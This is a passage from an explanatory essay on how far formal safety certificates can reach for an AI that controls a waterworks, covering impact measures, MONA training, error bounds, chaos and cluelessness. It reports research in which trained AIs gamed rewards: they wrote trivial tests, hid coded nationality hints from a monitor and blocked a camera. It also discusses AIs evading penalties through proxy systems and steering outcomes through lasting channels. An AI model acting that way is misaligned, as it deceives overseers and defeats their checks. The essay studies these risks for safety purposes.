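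Reach is close to 1 if the AI can get to state s quickly and 0 if it can't get there. Seawater would permanently ruin the empty aquifer, so every state with a full aquifer would become unreachable and the penalty would be large. The penalty therefore protects an aquifer that the specification omits, provided the world model includes it. Measures that penalise the AI for gaining abilities have another loophole, because the AI may be able to build a separate system that has them instead.

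### Training an AI to look one step ahead

Impact measures change what the AI is trying to maximise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, change how far ahead its training reaches. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns to choose actions that lead to high total reward, including rewards that come much later. It can therefore learn a long scheme whose early steps look pointless or harmless to people. With MONA, only the reward for the current step counts:

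**Ordinary training maximises: reward now + expected future rewards**

**MONA maximises: reward now + the overseer's approval of this step**

The overseer approves a step if it seems likely to be useful later. The AI can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the AI chooses an action, it has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of the current step, for instance by making a bad action sound wise.

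They compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods:

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then write code that passes them | Correct but trivial tests, and code that did badly on better, hidden tests | Lower measured reward, but better code |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it | Coded hints about nationality, and scores too high to be possible without it | About the best score possible without nationality |
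| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | The agent blocked the camera with one box and scored with both | The agent pushed in one box |

In the loan task, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer. The AI with ordinary training almost never set off the monitor. It learned to describe a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and then based its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply, while that of the AI with MONA training did not change.

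These results support the mechanism, but the researchers designed the tasks to bring out cheating that takes several steps. The first two tasks had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model by today's standards. In the programming task, the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. The camera task was a simple grid, where looking further ahead tended to improve performance but also made cheating more likely.

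The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the decision-maker finished the job, and the first step's approval depended on the result. The AI soon learned to hint at nationality again, because the hints led the frozen copy to better decisions. The overseer has to judge whether the step is sensible without looking at how it turned out.

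MONA can prevent a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved that move, so a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating people could mostly detect and correct. They expected it to become more valuable as AI strategies became harder to understand. MONA doesn't remove long-term goals that a model acquires in some other way, and it can't prevent cheating that takes only one step.

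For a waterworks, MONA mainly narrows the gap in time, because training would give the AI no reason to spend this month preparing for an advantage after the certificate expires. It protects the aquifer only if the overseer thinks to consider it. A 30-day pumping schedule submitted all at once would count as a single step and could contain any scheme that fits within those 30 days. The city would do better to have the AI propose one day's pumping at a time and have a hydrologist judge each proposal before its results are known.

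## How far ahead and how coarsely a bound stays informative

A city would need to restrain its optimiser less if the certificate covered more variables for longer. That may be mathematically impossible, or engineers may have chosen a 30-day horizon only to avoid modelling the aquifer. The answer depends on the variable, because bounds weaken over time for several reasons, only some of which lie in the world itself.

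### A small chance of error at every step

The simplest bound is the one that Dalrymple and colleagues give for a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. As noted earlier, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least:

**(1 − ε)ⁿ**

Take a waterworks with hourly steps and a model that is wrong in at most one hour in 10,000, so that ε = 0.0001:

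| Period | Steps | Probability of meeting the specification is at least |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 24 | 0.998 |
| 30 days | 720 | 0.93 |
| One year | 8,760 | 0.42 |
| Ten years | 87,600 | 0.0002 |

After ten years the bound is practically vacuous, though the water may still be safe. The bound counts every error in the model as a failure, and most errors, such as failing to predict a wet afternoon, would do no harm.

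Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if ε limits the chance of an error in each hour given that the model has been right so far. If the engineers know only the overall chance of an error in each hour, they have to add those chances of error instead. The guaranteed probability is then 0.93 after 30 days, 0.12 after a year and zero after 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

The same ε also has to hold over the whole period. An error rate from the first month can't be relied on in the second year if the aquifer runs dry in between.

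Finally, the bound requires a value for ε. If the hours are independent, N hours without an error show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3/N. The engineers would therefore need 30,000 error-free hours, or nearly three and a half years, to justify an ε of 0.0001. To promise 99% for a whole year, they would need an ε of about one in 870,000, which would take some 300 years of error-free records to justify. In practice, the available data may limit the guarantee to a much shorter horizon than the mathematics allows.

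### A danger score that creeps upwards

Steinhardt and Tedrake (2012), in *Finite-time regional verification of stochastic non-linear systems*, bound the risk with a score V that measures how close a system is to danger. V starts at V₀, is never negative, and is at least ρ in every unsafe state. While the system is safe, V may rise on average by at most c per hour.

To derive the bound, imagine that the system freezes at the moment it becomes unsafe. Freezing it adds nothing to the score, so the average score after T hours is still at most V₀ + cT. Every run that became unsafe along the way is now stuck at a score of ρ or more. There can't be many such runs, because they would pull the average up. If the average is 8.2 and ρ is 1,000, for example, at most 8.2 runs in a thousand can have reached 1,000. In general:

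**Pr(unsafe by time T) ≤ (V₀ + cT) / ρ**

With V₀ = 1, ρ = 1,000 and c = 0.01 an hour, the bound grows like this:

| Time | Chance of having become unsafe is at most |
|---|---|
| One day | 0.12% |
| 30 days | 0.82% |
| One year | 8.9% |
| 11.4 years | 100%, so the bound is vacuous |

If c were zero, the bound would stay at 0.1% for ever, which is the supermartingale case described earlier. But when noise persists, c usually can't be zero, because a random push from the state with the lowest score can only raise the score.

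Lasting noise can also make eventual failure certain if the system has no invariant, as described earlier. Suppose that from every safe state, the chance that noise causes a failure within the next month is at least one in a thousand. The chance of surviving k months is then at most 0.999ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

But "eventually" can be a long time. If the monthly risk is exactly one in a thousand, the system has an 89% chance of lasting ten years and an even chance of lasting 58 years. A city could reasonably accept that. Failure is certain eventually, so no guarantee can hold forever, but that doesn't by itself justify limiting the guarantee to 30 days rather than 30 years.

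*Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) shows that a limit on a model's error in one step does not, in general, extend to unlimited time, so making the model more accurate is not enough to turn a short guarantee into an endless one. For example, a model might give a valve that never sticks a one-in-a-million chance of sticking each hour. The model is almost exactly right about any single hour, but over unlimited time it predicts certain failure for a valve that always works.

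### When the proof is weaker than the system

A bound can also become vacuous because the method of proof is poor. The conference version of Steinhardt and Tedrake's paper includes a good example, a wheel made of bare spokes that rolls down a bumpy slope. The wheel fails if it stops. They estimated how many times a spoke would hit the ground before that happened, using several methods:

| Method | Impacts before failure |
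|---|---|
| Treat the noise as an extra variable in the score | 50 |
| Find the chance that a single stretch of slope is too shallow | 313 |
| Approximate the noise by a bell curve, then use the score | 12,647 |
| Divide the possible speeds into small cells and calculate almost exactly | 643,600 |

The two results that use the score are the times at which the bound on failure reaches 50%, while the others are average times to failure. The bell curve is an approximation, so the figure based on it isn't a strict guarantee for the real wheel. Even so, the estimates for one wheel differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and anyone who knew only the figure of 50 would think the wheel was unpredictable.

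Their method did better on a pendulum balanced upright. It certified that, from a fairly wide range of starting positions, the chance of the pendulum tilting by more than 30 degrees within an hour (360,000 steps) was less than one in a thousand. Near the centre of that range the true risk was probably closer to one in ten billion, so the bound was far too high there, but it was still low enough to be useful. The certified range was also not much smaller than the range that actually met the one-in-a-thousand limit.

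When a verifier can't certify a plan for longer than a month, the engineers should check whether a better proof would extend the guarantee before they conclude that the world is too unpredictable for a longer one.

### Errors that grow, add up or fade

The bounds so far concern random events and faults in the model. A forecast also starts from imperfect measurements, and how those measurement errors change over time depends on the system.

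In a chaotic system, errors grow in proportion to their size. The growth rate λ, called a Lyapunov exponent, determines how long a forecast stays within a given tolerance:

**error after T steps ≈ starting error × e^(λT)**

**horizon ≈ (1/λ) × log(tolerance / starting error)**

When errors grow exponentially, the length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even much better instruments extend it little. If errors double every day and the starting error is a thousandth of the tolerance, the forecast lasts about ten days. With instruments a thousand times more precise, it lasts about twenty.

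Other errors merely add up. If a flow meter is off by 10,000 litres a day, the estimate of the reservoir's contents will be off by a million litres after 100 days. A meter ten times as accurate gives a horizon ten times as long. Some errors fade. Suppose a dosing system halves any error in the chlorine concentration each day, while a new error of 0.01 milligrams per litre enters daily. The total error settles at 0.02, so if the city can tolerate 0.1, this kind of error does not limit the horizon.

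| What errors do | Error after a long time T | Effect of a tenfold better measurement or model |
|---|---|---|
| Grow (λ above zero) | Multiplies by e^λ each step | Adds a fixed amount of time |
| Add up (λ equal to zero) | T × error per step | Multiplies the horizon by ten |
| Fade (λ below zero) | At most (error per step) / (1 − e^λ) | Lowers a floor that was already permanent |

*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) proves all three laws for AI world models with built-in symmetries. In such a model, rotating the whole scene rotates the prediction, so accuracy in one orientation carries over to every other. If the symmetry is only approximate, the laws describe how quickly accuracy in different orientations can diverge. Wang also constructs a case in which the error grows exactly as fast as the formula allows. So when errors grow, the guarantee must end at a finite time, and no general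 proof that starts from the same small error can extend it.

The tests used simulated systems, one of which combined a chaotic variable with several slower ones. A trained model recovered the chaotic growth rate to within 0.4%, but Wang could certify that variable for only 3 to 10 steps, depending on the tolerance. A variable whose errors faded stayed within tolerance for all 90 steps of the test. On the Lorenz system, a classic set of three chaotic equations, the trained models' growth rates were within 1% to 8% of the true rate.

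A harder test used 40 variables arranged in a ring, a simple imitation of the atmosphere. A network with the ring's symmetry recovered all 40 growth rates almost perfectly. An ordinary network trained on the same data failed to recover them, and its estimate of the fastest rate was more than three times too high. This error mattered when a forecaster could check the true state only a limited number of times. When the forecaster used the symmetric network's horizon to time the checks, forecasts were outside the tolerance on a median of 10% of steps. With the ordinary network's horizon, the forecaster checked too often and ran out of checks early, and forecasts were outside the tolerance on 63% of steps. Recalibration with extra data removed this difference.

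That mistake was at least cautious. Underestimating the growth rate would be worse for a safety certificate, because it would make the horizon too long.

Wang's method doesn't always produce a usable horizon. In a simulation of pushing a block across a table, errors neither grew nor faded much, and the measured growth rate was almost unrelated to how long forecasts stayed accurate. Wang also developed a stricter certificate, calculated from the model's own equations. It was exact on some strongly chaotic systems, but on a less regular one it became conservative and the procedure gave no result. All these results concern small errors, and a horizon calculated from a learned model still depends on how closely that model matches the real system.

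### What a coarse model has to allow for

Grouping detailed states together makes verification easier but loses information. The bound survives only if the coarse model is a *sound abstraction*, meaning that its predicted possibilities include everything the detailed model allows. In symbols, with h again reading the coarse state off the detailed one:

**If s can lead to s′, then h(s) can lead to h(s′) in the coarse model.**

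A model that tracks only the reservoir level therefore has to predict a range for tomorrow's level that is wide enough to cover any state of the wells. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this imprecision, noting that a more abstract model may be easier to verify but less accurate. Their most ambitious suggestion is a world model formally verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Even that would leave gaps, because whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on what human cells are like as well as on the laws of physics.

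The usual tool for probabilities is the *interval Markov decision process*, the interval abstraction that Dalrymple recommended. It gives a range for the probability of moving between cells of grouped states, and the verifier assumes the most harmful value in each range. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains how to build such a model from sampled data. If the system is linear, enough samples ensure that each probability is either exactly zero or has a range that excludes zero. If the system is nonlinear, some ranges may include zero, leaving it unclear whether those transitions are possible.

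That ambiguity hardly matters over a month, but it becomes decisive over longer periods. Suppose the verifier can show only that the daily chance of failure is somewhere between 0 and 0.001. Compare this with a system whose daily chance is known to lie between 0.0005 and 0.001:

| Period | Total risk if the daily chance is 0 to 0.001 | Total risk if it is 0.0005 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 to 3% | 1.5% to 3% |
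| One year | 0 to 31% | 17% to 31% |
| Ten years | 0 to 97% | 84% to 97% |
| For ever | 0 to 100% | 100% |

Both systems get the same upper bound, and a verifier that has to be cautious would refuse to certify either over a ten-year horizon. But the first system may be perfectly safe, and more data could show that, while the second is likely to fail.

Dalrymple defended interval models, arguing that their bounds are sound even when too loose to approve anything. But Dalrymple didn't expect existing methods to scale well, and thought proofs would need AI-guided search and arguments that don't rely on one enormous grid. In Dalrymple's view, the hard part is finding a way to combine models with different levels of detail.

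The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten bands per variable, three variables make 1,000 cells and ten make ten billion. Steinhardt and Tedrake compared their score with a grid method on a heating system where noise can push rooms outside their permitted temperatures. The grid method took 11 hours for five rooms, while the score took about 17 seconds per check for seven rooms in a slightly simplified version of the problem.

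Much of the looseness in the bound comes from assuming the worst value in every interval. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) describes this for systems with random delays. If a repair takes a random time between one and two hours, the coarse model assumes it always takes whatever time in that range does the most damage, which would rarely happen by chance.

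Better abstractions limit the adversary's choices. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) discusses models that bound the chance of moving to a whole group of cells, as well as to each cell. Suppose the reservoir has at most a 0.2% chance of falling into each of three dangerous bands, but at most a 0.3% chance of falling into any of the three. With only the separate intervals, the verifier would have to assume a combined chance of 0.6%. The group bound halves that, which roughly doubles the time before the accumulated risk reaches the city's limit.

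### Keeping the average after losing the detail

Since a coarser certificate can last longer, a city can trade detail for time. How much time it gains depends on what "coarser" means.

Allowing a larger error in a chaotic variable keeps a bound informative for only slightly longer. If errors double daily, a tolerance ten times as wide adds about three days. Bounding an average instead can add far more time. A hydrologist can give a reasonable range for next spring's total rainfall, even though nobody can forecast the rain on a particular day that season.

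Averages over longer periods are easier to predict when random variations cancel out. Suppose the city uses 10 million litres a day, give or take a million, and each day's variation is independent. The typical error in the average is 1.8% over 30 days and 0.5% over a year. But the typical error in the total grows from 5.5 million litres to 19 million. The reservoir's level depends on the total, so it is harder to predict a year ahead than a month ahead, even though average demand is easier to predict over the longer period.

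The level stays predictable only if something pulls it back, such as a controller that pumps more when the reservoir is low. With this feedback, errors fade instead of adding up. A certificate for pressure or chlorine, which the AI continually corrects, could therefore reasonably last much longer than one for the aquifer, which nobody is correcting. A steady error in estimating demand also accumulates. If average demand is 1% higher than the engineers think, their estimate of total use will be 36.5 million litres too low after a year.

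Detailed weather forecasts fail within weeks, but the coarser pattern of the seasons returns every year because sunlight and the loss of heat to space keep pulling temperatures back toward their usual seasonal values. In physics-based simulations, tiny errors grow quickly around thunderstorms and other areas of rising, condensing air, then spread until they affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

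This is more severe than ordinary chaos because small errors grow faster than large ones. Each tenfold improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the last. Suppose the first adds four days, the next adds two and the next adds one. If the gains keep halving, all the improvements together will add less than eight days. If the weather works like this, better instruments cannot extend forecasts past a fixed horizon.

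### What machine-learned forecasts reveal

AI weather models forecast very well, and they don't seem to have this limit. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, gave one such model tiny errors in its starting conditions and found that the errors did not grow quickly at first. According to their university, LMU Munich, the model would significantly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested several more models. Some showed no sign of a limit. In others, errors did grow quickly at first, but because of numerical noise.

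*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. In a simulated system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks given only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them about seven times better than networks given everything. But errors in the slow-variable networks grew about eight times too slowly.

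The official versions of Pangu-Weather, another AI weather model, showed a similar pattern. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves one hour at a time gave them for only 2.0 days, although its errors grew more realistically. The one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, and each step adds its own errors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The simulated system is better evidence, because networks trained only on its slow variables mostly lacked realistic error growth even with the shortest steps.

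A coarse model can make excellent forecasts without being a sound abstraction, because it learns the average effect of the missing details and leaves out the rare cases in which they combine to change the outcome. This matters little for today's weather forecasts, whose starting errors are fairly large. But if a verifier calculated a certificate's horizon from the model's own growth rate, a rate eight times too low would make the horizon eight times too long.

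Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more worried about climate models, which people use to project decades ahead. AI models can closely match the statistics of the present climate, but simplified ones with missing variables have failed to reproduce how a system responds when outside conditions change. A waterworks model could fail in the same way, describing average demand accurately until the AI's own decisions changed how people used water.

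There is also evidence that the two-week limit is less firm than it looks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, an AI model that forecasts global weather on a one-degree grid. They ran it from a past date, compared the forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set with longer optimisation, forecasts of the main pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days and measurably better than ordinary ones for 33 days.

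These results show that starting conditions exist from which the model can follow the real weather for a month. They don't show that anybody could find those conditions in time, because the search used the weather the model was supposed to predict. They also don't cover anything as small as a thunderstorm. Some of the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's own faults. When the researchers gave the improved starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error fell by 21% at most.

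In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting conditions had, so a good fit to past weather doesn't show whether errors came from the starting conditions or the model. To help separate the two, they also tested changes to the starting conditions on Pangu-Weather and kept only those that helped both models. This reduced the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%.

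A certificate's useful horizon is how far ahead people can predict from what they know at the start. On current evidence, that is still a couple of weeks for detailed weather and far longer for seasonal averages.

### Measuring the horizon

A city could measure its horizon by testing the world model on old records. Engineers would give the model only the data available on some past date and have it predict a range for each macro variable 1, 30, 90 and 365 days later. They would repeat this for many dates and count how often the real value fell outside the range. The count includes errors caused by variables the model omits, as long as the records are long enough for those variables to have had an effect.

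They should then repeat the test with better or worse starting data. If halving the starting error always adds the same few days, the variable is chaotic and a long-horizon certificate isn't achievable. If halving the error doubles the horizon, better meters are worth buying. If it makes no difference, either the starting errors fade or errors in the model are limiting the horizon, and a second, independently built model would help show which.

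For a chaotic variable, Wang shows how to turn an estimated error growth rate into a range for the horizon. If the rate is between 0.08 and 0.12 a day and the starting error is a thousandth of the tolerance, the horizon is between 58 and 86 days, and a cautious city would use 58. Halving the uncertainty in the rate takes about four times as much data. If the range for the rate includes zero, the method gives no horizon. The range accounts only for sampling error, so a consistently wrong model can produce a narrow range around the wrong rate.

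Bounding the risk of rare failures takes far more evidence. To keep the risk from model error below 1% over 30 days, the daily chance of an error has to be below about one in 3,000. A single waterworks would need about 25 years of error-free days to support that. A hundred similar waterworks could collect the same number of days in three months, provided they really are similar and don't share a fault that would affect them all at once.

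None of these figures would stay valid indefinitely, because the AI will change the system it controls. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) criticises current estimates of abstraction error as conservative and often fixed in advance. In one example, a warehouse robot discovers a rarely used shortcut, which its model predicts is safe only because no forklift has yet appeared there in the data. Delgrange proposes updating the estimates as the robot works and using them to set how far ahead it may plan. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test this idea, but a waterworks could apply it simply by shortening the period the next certificate covers whenever readings begin to differ from the model's predictions.

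Calculating a lower bound on the risk as well as an upper one is the most direct way to tell whether a short horizon is necessary. If the ten-year risk is between 0 and 97%, more data or a better proof might justify a ten-year certificate. If it is between 84% and 97%, the risk itself is too high for a ten-year certificate, and the city needs a different waterworks.

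## Whether long-run effects matter when nobody steers them

The AI's effects will outlast any certificate. Starting a pump an hour early may change which storms reach the city in ten years, and a restricted guarantee sets no limit on such effects. How much the city should worry depends on whether starting the pump early only changes which future occurs or also makes a bad future more likely.

An action can affect whether a later event happens without changing its probability. Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, analyses the butterfly whose flap leads to a tornado a month later. Tornadoes are rare at any given place and time, so if the butterfly had kept still, this one very probably wouldn't have occurred. Yet the chance of a tornado was the same whether or not the butterfly flapped. Park compares this to reshuffling an already shuffled deck, which changes the top card but not the chance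 that it is an ace.

### How chaos evens out the odds

Park explains this with a property of chaotic systems called *mixing*. If A is a large-scale event now and B is a large-scale event at a later time t, then in a mixing system:

**Pr(B at time t, given A at time 0) → Pr(B) as t grows**

The chance of B returns to its long-run value, whatever A was.

A simple system shows how this happens. A number x between 0 and 1 represents the weather. Each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. There is a storm whenever x is below 0.1, which in the long run is 10% of the time. Two runs that start a millionth apart will be about half the range apart after 19 steps, so a tiny disturbance soon leads to different weather.

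In practice, nobody knows the starting point exactly. Suppose that x starts somewhere between 0.300 and 0.301 if the pump stays off, and between 0.302 and 0.303 if the AI starts it, with every value in the range equally likely:

| Step | Chance of a storm, pump off | Chance of a storm, pump on |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 22% | 0% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The pump makes a real difference at step 8. By step 10, each range covers every possible kind of weather, and the odds are the same with or without the pump. But whether a storm occurs at step 20 still depends on the pump.

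This doubling rule is half of the "baker's map", a standard example that Park discusses. Differences in the map's second number halve at each step, so some disturbances fade instead of spreading. Park notes that proving a system is chaotic is notoriously difficult, and assumes that the weather is close enough. For a real city, mixing is therefore a good scientific argument, but a verifier could not certify it.

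Mixing also evens out differences only in a system's state, not in its rules. Park mentions that the long-run pattern of the weather shifts with the seasons and atmospheric chemistry. In the simple system, suppose that a storm floods the city only when x is below 0.1. If the city then builds on its flood plain, so that any x below 0.15 causes a flood, the chance of a flood rises to 15% and stays there.

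### Specifying odds instead of events

A safety specification could forbid the AI to cause any storm that would not have happened anyway:

**Pr(a storm if the AI acts, but none if it does nothing) ≤ ε**

No useful action could pass this test. Once the two runs have become unrelated, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, however harmless the action was. The AI is just as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, but the rule ignores that. A specification about odds is much easier to meet:

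**Pr(a storm if the AI acts) − Pr(a storm if it does nothing) ≤ ε**

At step 20 this difference is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The rule therefore permits butterfly effects, but a similar rule about floods, with ε below 5 percentage points, would forbid building on the flood plain. Like the impact measures described earlier, the rule needs a suitable definition of "doing nothing".

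The online post *Does butterfly affect?* also favours looking at the odds. It proposes asking how far the butterfly shifts the whole range of possible worlds. In a world full of other small disturbances, one flap makes no noticeable difference. The post compares this to water that is still liquid below its freezing point. In a spotless room, a single speck of dust may make the water freeze, but in an ordinary room another speck would have done the same a moment later.

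One commenter replied that the usual test of a cause is to remove it and hold everything else fixed, and that by this test a tiny disturbance like a butterfly's flap can have large effects, such as sending a hurricane to Florida instead of Mexico. This is correct, but a certificate has to limit risk, and the flap doesn't add any. Another comment, which is harder to answer, is that noise is only what a forecaster doesn't know, so a far better forecaster who tracked every wing on Earth might see that one flap raised the chance of a tornado. The flap therefore leaves the odds unchanged only relative to what a given forecaster knows, which becomes important if an AI knows more than the verifier.

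### Why most biases disappear from history

Nobody can show that human history is mixing, but Shiller argues for a similar conclusion in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. He is responding to a story that the philosopher James Lenman published in 2000. In the story, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so his mercy leads to millions of deaths two thousand years later.

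Shiller replies that if the world contains genuine chance, sparing the woman left open an enormous number of possible futures. There is no reason to think genocidal dictators were more common in those futures than in the ones her death would have left open. Her descendants would have been as varied as anyone else's. Shiller argues that the futures left open by two ordinary actions are like two large random samples from the same population, which look much alike.

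Shiller uses two coins to illustrate how a bias disappears. One lands heads 98% of the time and the other lands tails 98% of the time. A player tosses one coin repeatedly, but switches to the other after any toss that goes against the coin's bias. On the hundredth toss, the chance of heads is about 50.8% if the player started with the heads coin and 49.2% if the player started with the tails coin. By the five-hundredth toss, the difference between these chances is about one in 700 million.

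The result changes if a coin can become permanent. Suppose each toss also has a 2% chance of fixing the current coin for the rest of the game. The player then ends up with the starting coin about two times in three, however long the game lasts. Shiller accepts that some special actions have lasting effects of this kind, and claims only that routine actions rarely do. An AI that controls a city's water for years may take actions that aren't routine.

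### When nobody can tell which way the effects go

Lenman used the bandit story to argue that people are *clueless* about which of their actions are best, because unforeseeable consequences outweigh the foreseeable ones. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, agrees that these consequences neither fade nor cancel out. If an action has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will typically be about 80 units from zero. But the average over all the possibilities is still zero, so the unforeseeable effects don't change the action's expected value.

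Greaves calls these cases *simple*. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. It seems reasonable to give both the same probability. Critics point out that assigning equal probabilities whenever evidence is lacking leads to contradictions. If a book that nobody has seen is either red or not red, the rule gives a probability of one half that it is red, but if it could be any of ten colours, the rule gives one tenth. Greaves therefore relies on the rule only where the stories match exactly. Where mixing applies, it gives a firmer reason for equal probabilities, because the odds even out for almost any beliefs about the starting state.

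In *complex* cases, there are real reasons to expect large effects in each direction, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to assume that they balance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

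The distinction is still useful at the waterworks. Starting a pump an hour early is a simple case, while making water cheaper and more reliable for years is a complex one. The city might grow until it depends on an aquifer that can't support it, or it might spend the savings on better pipes.

### Whether bracketing justifies a horizon

If people are clueless about some consequences, perhaps they should set those consequences aside and decide on the rest. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, call this *bracketing*. They start from an example by Andreas Mogensen (2021), in which a donor chooses between a malaria charity and a charity that grants wishes to sick children, and they add some invented numbers:

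| | Malaria charity | Wish charity |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the child it helps | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that natural resources later run out | 30% to 80% | 30% |
| Expected total, including future generations | −60 to 15 | 6 |

Future generations gain 50 units if resources last and lose 100 if they run out. The malaria charity's total could be higher or lower than 6, so neither choice is better under every plausible probability. Bracketing leaves future generations out and compares 10 with 1, so the donor should choose the malaria charity.

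Bracketing resembles a restricted guarantee, but it doesn't support a fixed end date. Kollin and colleagues distinguish it from giving less weight to later effects, because people can be more clueless about an earlier effect than a later one. Engineers who know that the cheapest plan will empty the aquifer on day 45 aren't clueless about that effect, so they can't bracket it just because the certificate ends on day 30. But they may be clueless about how the plan affects residents' trust in the water company during the first week.

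Bracketing and verification also treat uncertainty in opposite ways. Suppose that a cheap pumping plan has between a 1% and a 60% chance of ruining the aquifer within ten years, while an expensive plan has a 5% chance. Which plan is safer depends on which candidate model is right. If ruin would be bad enough, a city that uses bracketing sets aside the aquifer's future users and chooses the cheap plan to save money. A verifier that allows at most a 10% chance of ruin would reject the cheap plan because its chance could be as high as 60%. Bracketing is a theory of how to choose when every option has unknown effects, and it would be reckless to treat it as evidence that those effects are safe.

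Philosophers have other objections to it:

- **It can rank options in a circle.** Different comparisons leave out different people, so A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Kollin and colleagues propose a rule for sequences of choices that stops anyone exploiting this.
- **It depends on how one divides up the world.** People who will exist only if the city chooses one plan are hard to compare across plans. Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time may work better than individual people.
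- **It may undervalue information.** They concede that their rule for sequences may not always recommend finding out more when that seems clearly right. A city that followed it might not drill a test well.

Bracketing also has two versions. One leaves out each person about whom the decision-maker is clueless. Following it can lead the decision-maker to choose an option whose total value is certain to be lower, because someone who is clueless about two people separately may still know what is best for them together. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version based on the largest groups whose combined interests are clear.

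The debate is still open. An online competition in August 2026 drew 76 essays replying to the cluelessness argument. One of them, *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, defends choosing rationally within a "cluelessness horizon". The judges were Mogensen and two of bracketing's inventors, Clifton and DiGiovanni. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the essays did not significantly change the judges' minds. DiGiovanni doubted that even the best-justified versions of bracketing would guide people's choices, since a malaria donation is good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

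### Steering through chaos

Park's result says that the odds even out for almost any spread of starting states. The exception that matters for AI is a spread that somebody has tailored to a particular outcome. Influence is *undirected* if it is only a side effect of a plan, and *steered* if somebody or something selected the plan to produce that influence. An AI would be steering if it chose when to start the pump because of how the timing would affect a distant storm.

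Chaos makes long-run effects very difficult to steer. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends in disaster. No intelligence could plan this, because at some point the chain would pass through something too chaotic to predict. In the simple weather system, choosing the weather 100 steps ahead with one nudge would require knowing x to about 30 decimal places. Park cites a calculation about two oxygen atoms colliding in a container. By their 56th collision, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would have noticeably changed where they meet.

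Repeated correction is much easier. AI Impacts points out that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions every day. In the simple system, a nudge of 0.01 moves the weather by 0.32 five steps later, while a measurement error of 0.001 grows to only 0.032. A controller could therefore steer away from each storm it saw coming. This influence lasts only as long as the controller keeps acting, so Dalrymple's shutdown timer would be a good defence against it.

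An AI could also avoid the chaos. AI Impacts gives the example of pinball, where nobody can predict the ball after several bounces, but a player can do better by hitting it away from the most chaotic parts of the board. Similarly, an AI with long-term aims could act through things that keep their state.

### Channels that last

A *lasting channel* is anything that preserves a difference long after the action that made it. Infrastructure does this because concrete and steel change slowly. Institutions do it because people enforce rules and train their successors to follow them, and records do it because people copy them. Self-copying software can outlast the deletion of any one copy, as long as each copy makes more than one successor on average.

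Repair makes many of these channels durable. Suppose each copy of a stored instruction has a 1% chance of corruption each month. A single copy has a 30% chance of surviving ten years. If a system keeps three copies and resets them each month to match the majority, the instruction has a 96% chance of surviving. Repair preserves the original choice by removing small errors, whereas chaos magnifies small differences until they no longer affect the odds.

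Lasting channels matter even if nobody is steering. An AI that empties the aquifer to save money leaves the city worse off for good, although it never aimed at that result. The possibilities are therefore:

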